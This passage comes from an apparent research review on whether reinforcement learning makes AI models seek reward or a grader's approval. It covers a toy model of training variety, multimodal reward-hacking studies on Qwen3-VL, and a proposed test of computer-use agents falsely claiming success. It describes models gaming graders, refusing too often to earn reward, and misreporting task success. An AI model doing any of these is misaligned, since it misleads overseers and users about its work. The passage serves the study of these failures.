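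The trend comes from one training run at one company and may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain the different results, but neither experiment varied these.

### Why varied training might favour approval

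Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because "find out what the grader wants" works in many environments. Most arguments of this kind are qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for testing them with measurements in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

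A simplified calculation shows how variety in training environments could matter. Let a strategy's odds be its frequency divided by the frequency of ineffective attempts. Suppose training lasts 1,000 updates, and each update in which the strategy earns reward adds 0.01 to its log odds. A habit that suits one environment starts with log odds of −3, and a general strategy of pleasing the grader starts with −7, so the habit is initially about 55 times as common.

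- With one environment, both gain 10. The habit ends at 7 and the general strategy at 3, so the habit is still 55 times as common.
- With ten environments, each needs its own habit and supplies only 100 updates. Each habit gains 1 and ends at −2. The general strategy gains from all 1,000 updates and ends at 3, which makes it about 150 times as common as the habit in each environment.

The calculation assumes that what the agent learns about pleasing one grader carries over completely to the next. If little carries over, variety gives the general strategy little advantage. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when variety and starting frequency are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

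"Do what the user asked" is also a general strategy, so all ten environments would reinforce it too. Variety explains why training might produce some general aim instead of a collection of habits. Which aim training favors depends on how common each was at the start and how often the graders err. If the graders' flaws differ across environments, a policy that adapts to each grader gains reward in all of them, unlike a trick that fools only one grader.

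Growth equations of this kind can make useful forecasts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which the log-odds of a behaviour change according to its selective advantage, which is how many standard deviations its rewards lie above those of the alternatives. After fitting one constant to one run, the team used measurements from before training to predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A related equation predicted gains in individual parts of the reward across 318 runs, and the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. Like the check in CriticHack, these forecasts concern behaviours that someone has already identified and measured. The forecast would be the same whether a behaviour came from a habit or an aim.

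### Models that see images but answer to simple rules

Two studies from the summer of 2026 used models that take in images or video. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. The first of three rewards scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The second also compared the answer's keywords with a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for whether the answer mentioned things in the picture. The table shows the share of answers after training that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL 235B, classified as reward hacking.

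| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With reference answers | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With keywords about the picture | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but most of the improvement came below 8 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than those of its starting version in 54.9% of comparisons under the first reward and 26.4% under the second. Hacking was also more common on pictures and questions near the border between harmless and risky, where the reward and the larger model disagreed most.

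In several settings, hacking was more common among the answers whose reward had risen than among all answers, so training had done more than leave old faults uncorrected. When Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, the hacking rate also depended on the algorithm. With GRPO, it was between 48% and 53% at every model size tested. With RLOO it was 67–68%, and with DAPO it fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

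The keyword check made hacking worse at all four sizes because a model could pass it by naming objects without looking at them properly. For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keywords with a VLM judge that checked whether the picture supported the answer, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that extra visual evidence helps only if the judge of that evidence is reliable. That is plausible, but they changed the task as well as the judge. They also used the chart judge model to measure hacking, so part of the small improvement could come from answers that suited that model.

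The other study took its reward from an answer key rather than a judge. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL 8B on multiple-choice questions about videos, then shuffled the frames of test videos to see whether the answers changed. Before training had much effect, 75–78% of the answers stayed the same. Between about the 16th and 24th training steps, that share rose to about 91% as the model learned to answer without following the order of events. The rise came at almost the same point in two separate runs.

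Xu then subtracted a penalty λ from the reward whenever a correct answer survived the shuffling.

| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% |

With λ = 1, the shortcut first grew almost as strong as it did without a penalty, then weakened. When Xu introduced this penalty before the shortcut appeared, the share of unchanged answers fell to 60%, but when the shortcut was already established, the share was still 78–88% after the same number of training steps. If other shortcuts develop this way, they will be harder to remove for a laboratory that waits for a visible problem before correcting the reward.

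Xu interprets the loss of accuracy as the removal of lucky guesses, but the penalty itself may also have done some damage. A correct answer in the right format earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1. At λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is less than a wrong answer earns, and at λ = 2 it earns −1. If a single frame is enough to answer a question, the model is penalized for answering it correctly. The training may therefore have taught the model to change its answers after shuffling without necessarily teaching it to watch the video.

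Both studies found shortcuts that are consistent with habits. A model can learn to refuse too often or ignore the order of frames without representing the grader at all. Neither study changed what the model believed about its reward, so their results don't distinguish a shortcut from an aim.

### Which agents could aim at a judge's approval

The evidence that models aim for approval comes from o3, on tasks consisting of text and code. The NetHack agent's judge also worked only with text. Yao's and Xu's models processed images, but nearly all their rewards came from fixed rules. None of these experiments trained an agent on a VLM's judgments and then tested what it was aiming for, so how far their results apply to such agents depends on how similar those agents are to o3.

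A robot policy that only turns images into movements hasn't been trained on text about graders, and it can't seek reward in Højmark and colleagues' sense unless it somehow represents the judge. It can still learn to hide an object from a camera, possibly in many positions, but a better judge and more training should correct much of that.

Computer-use agents are much closer to o3. They are built on models trained on text about reinforcement learning, they often work with code, and they can write messages to whoever reviews them. Their judges also tend to accept false claims of success, an error the agents can exploit. SIMA 2 is somewhere in between, because it is a fine-tuned Gemini model but its actions are key presses and mouse movements.

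Højmark and colleagues' method could be applied to a computer-use agent almost unchanged. One copy of the agent would learn from documents that its judge relies on the agent's closing message while users care about the saved files, and a second copy would learn the reverse. Both would then attempt tasks they can't finish. If the first copy claimed success more often, and the difference grew during training on a VLM's verdicts, that would be direct evidence that the training had taught the agent to seek the judge's approval.
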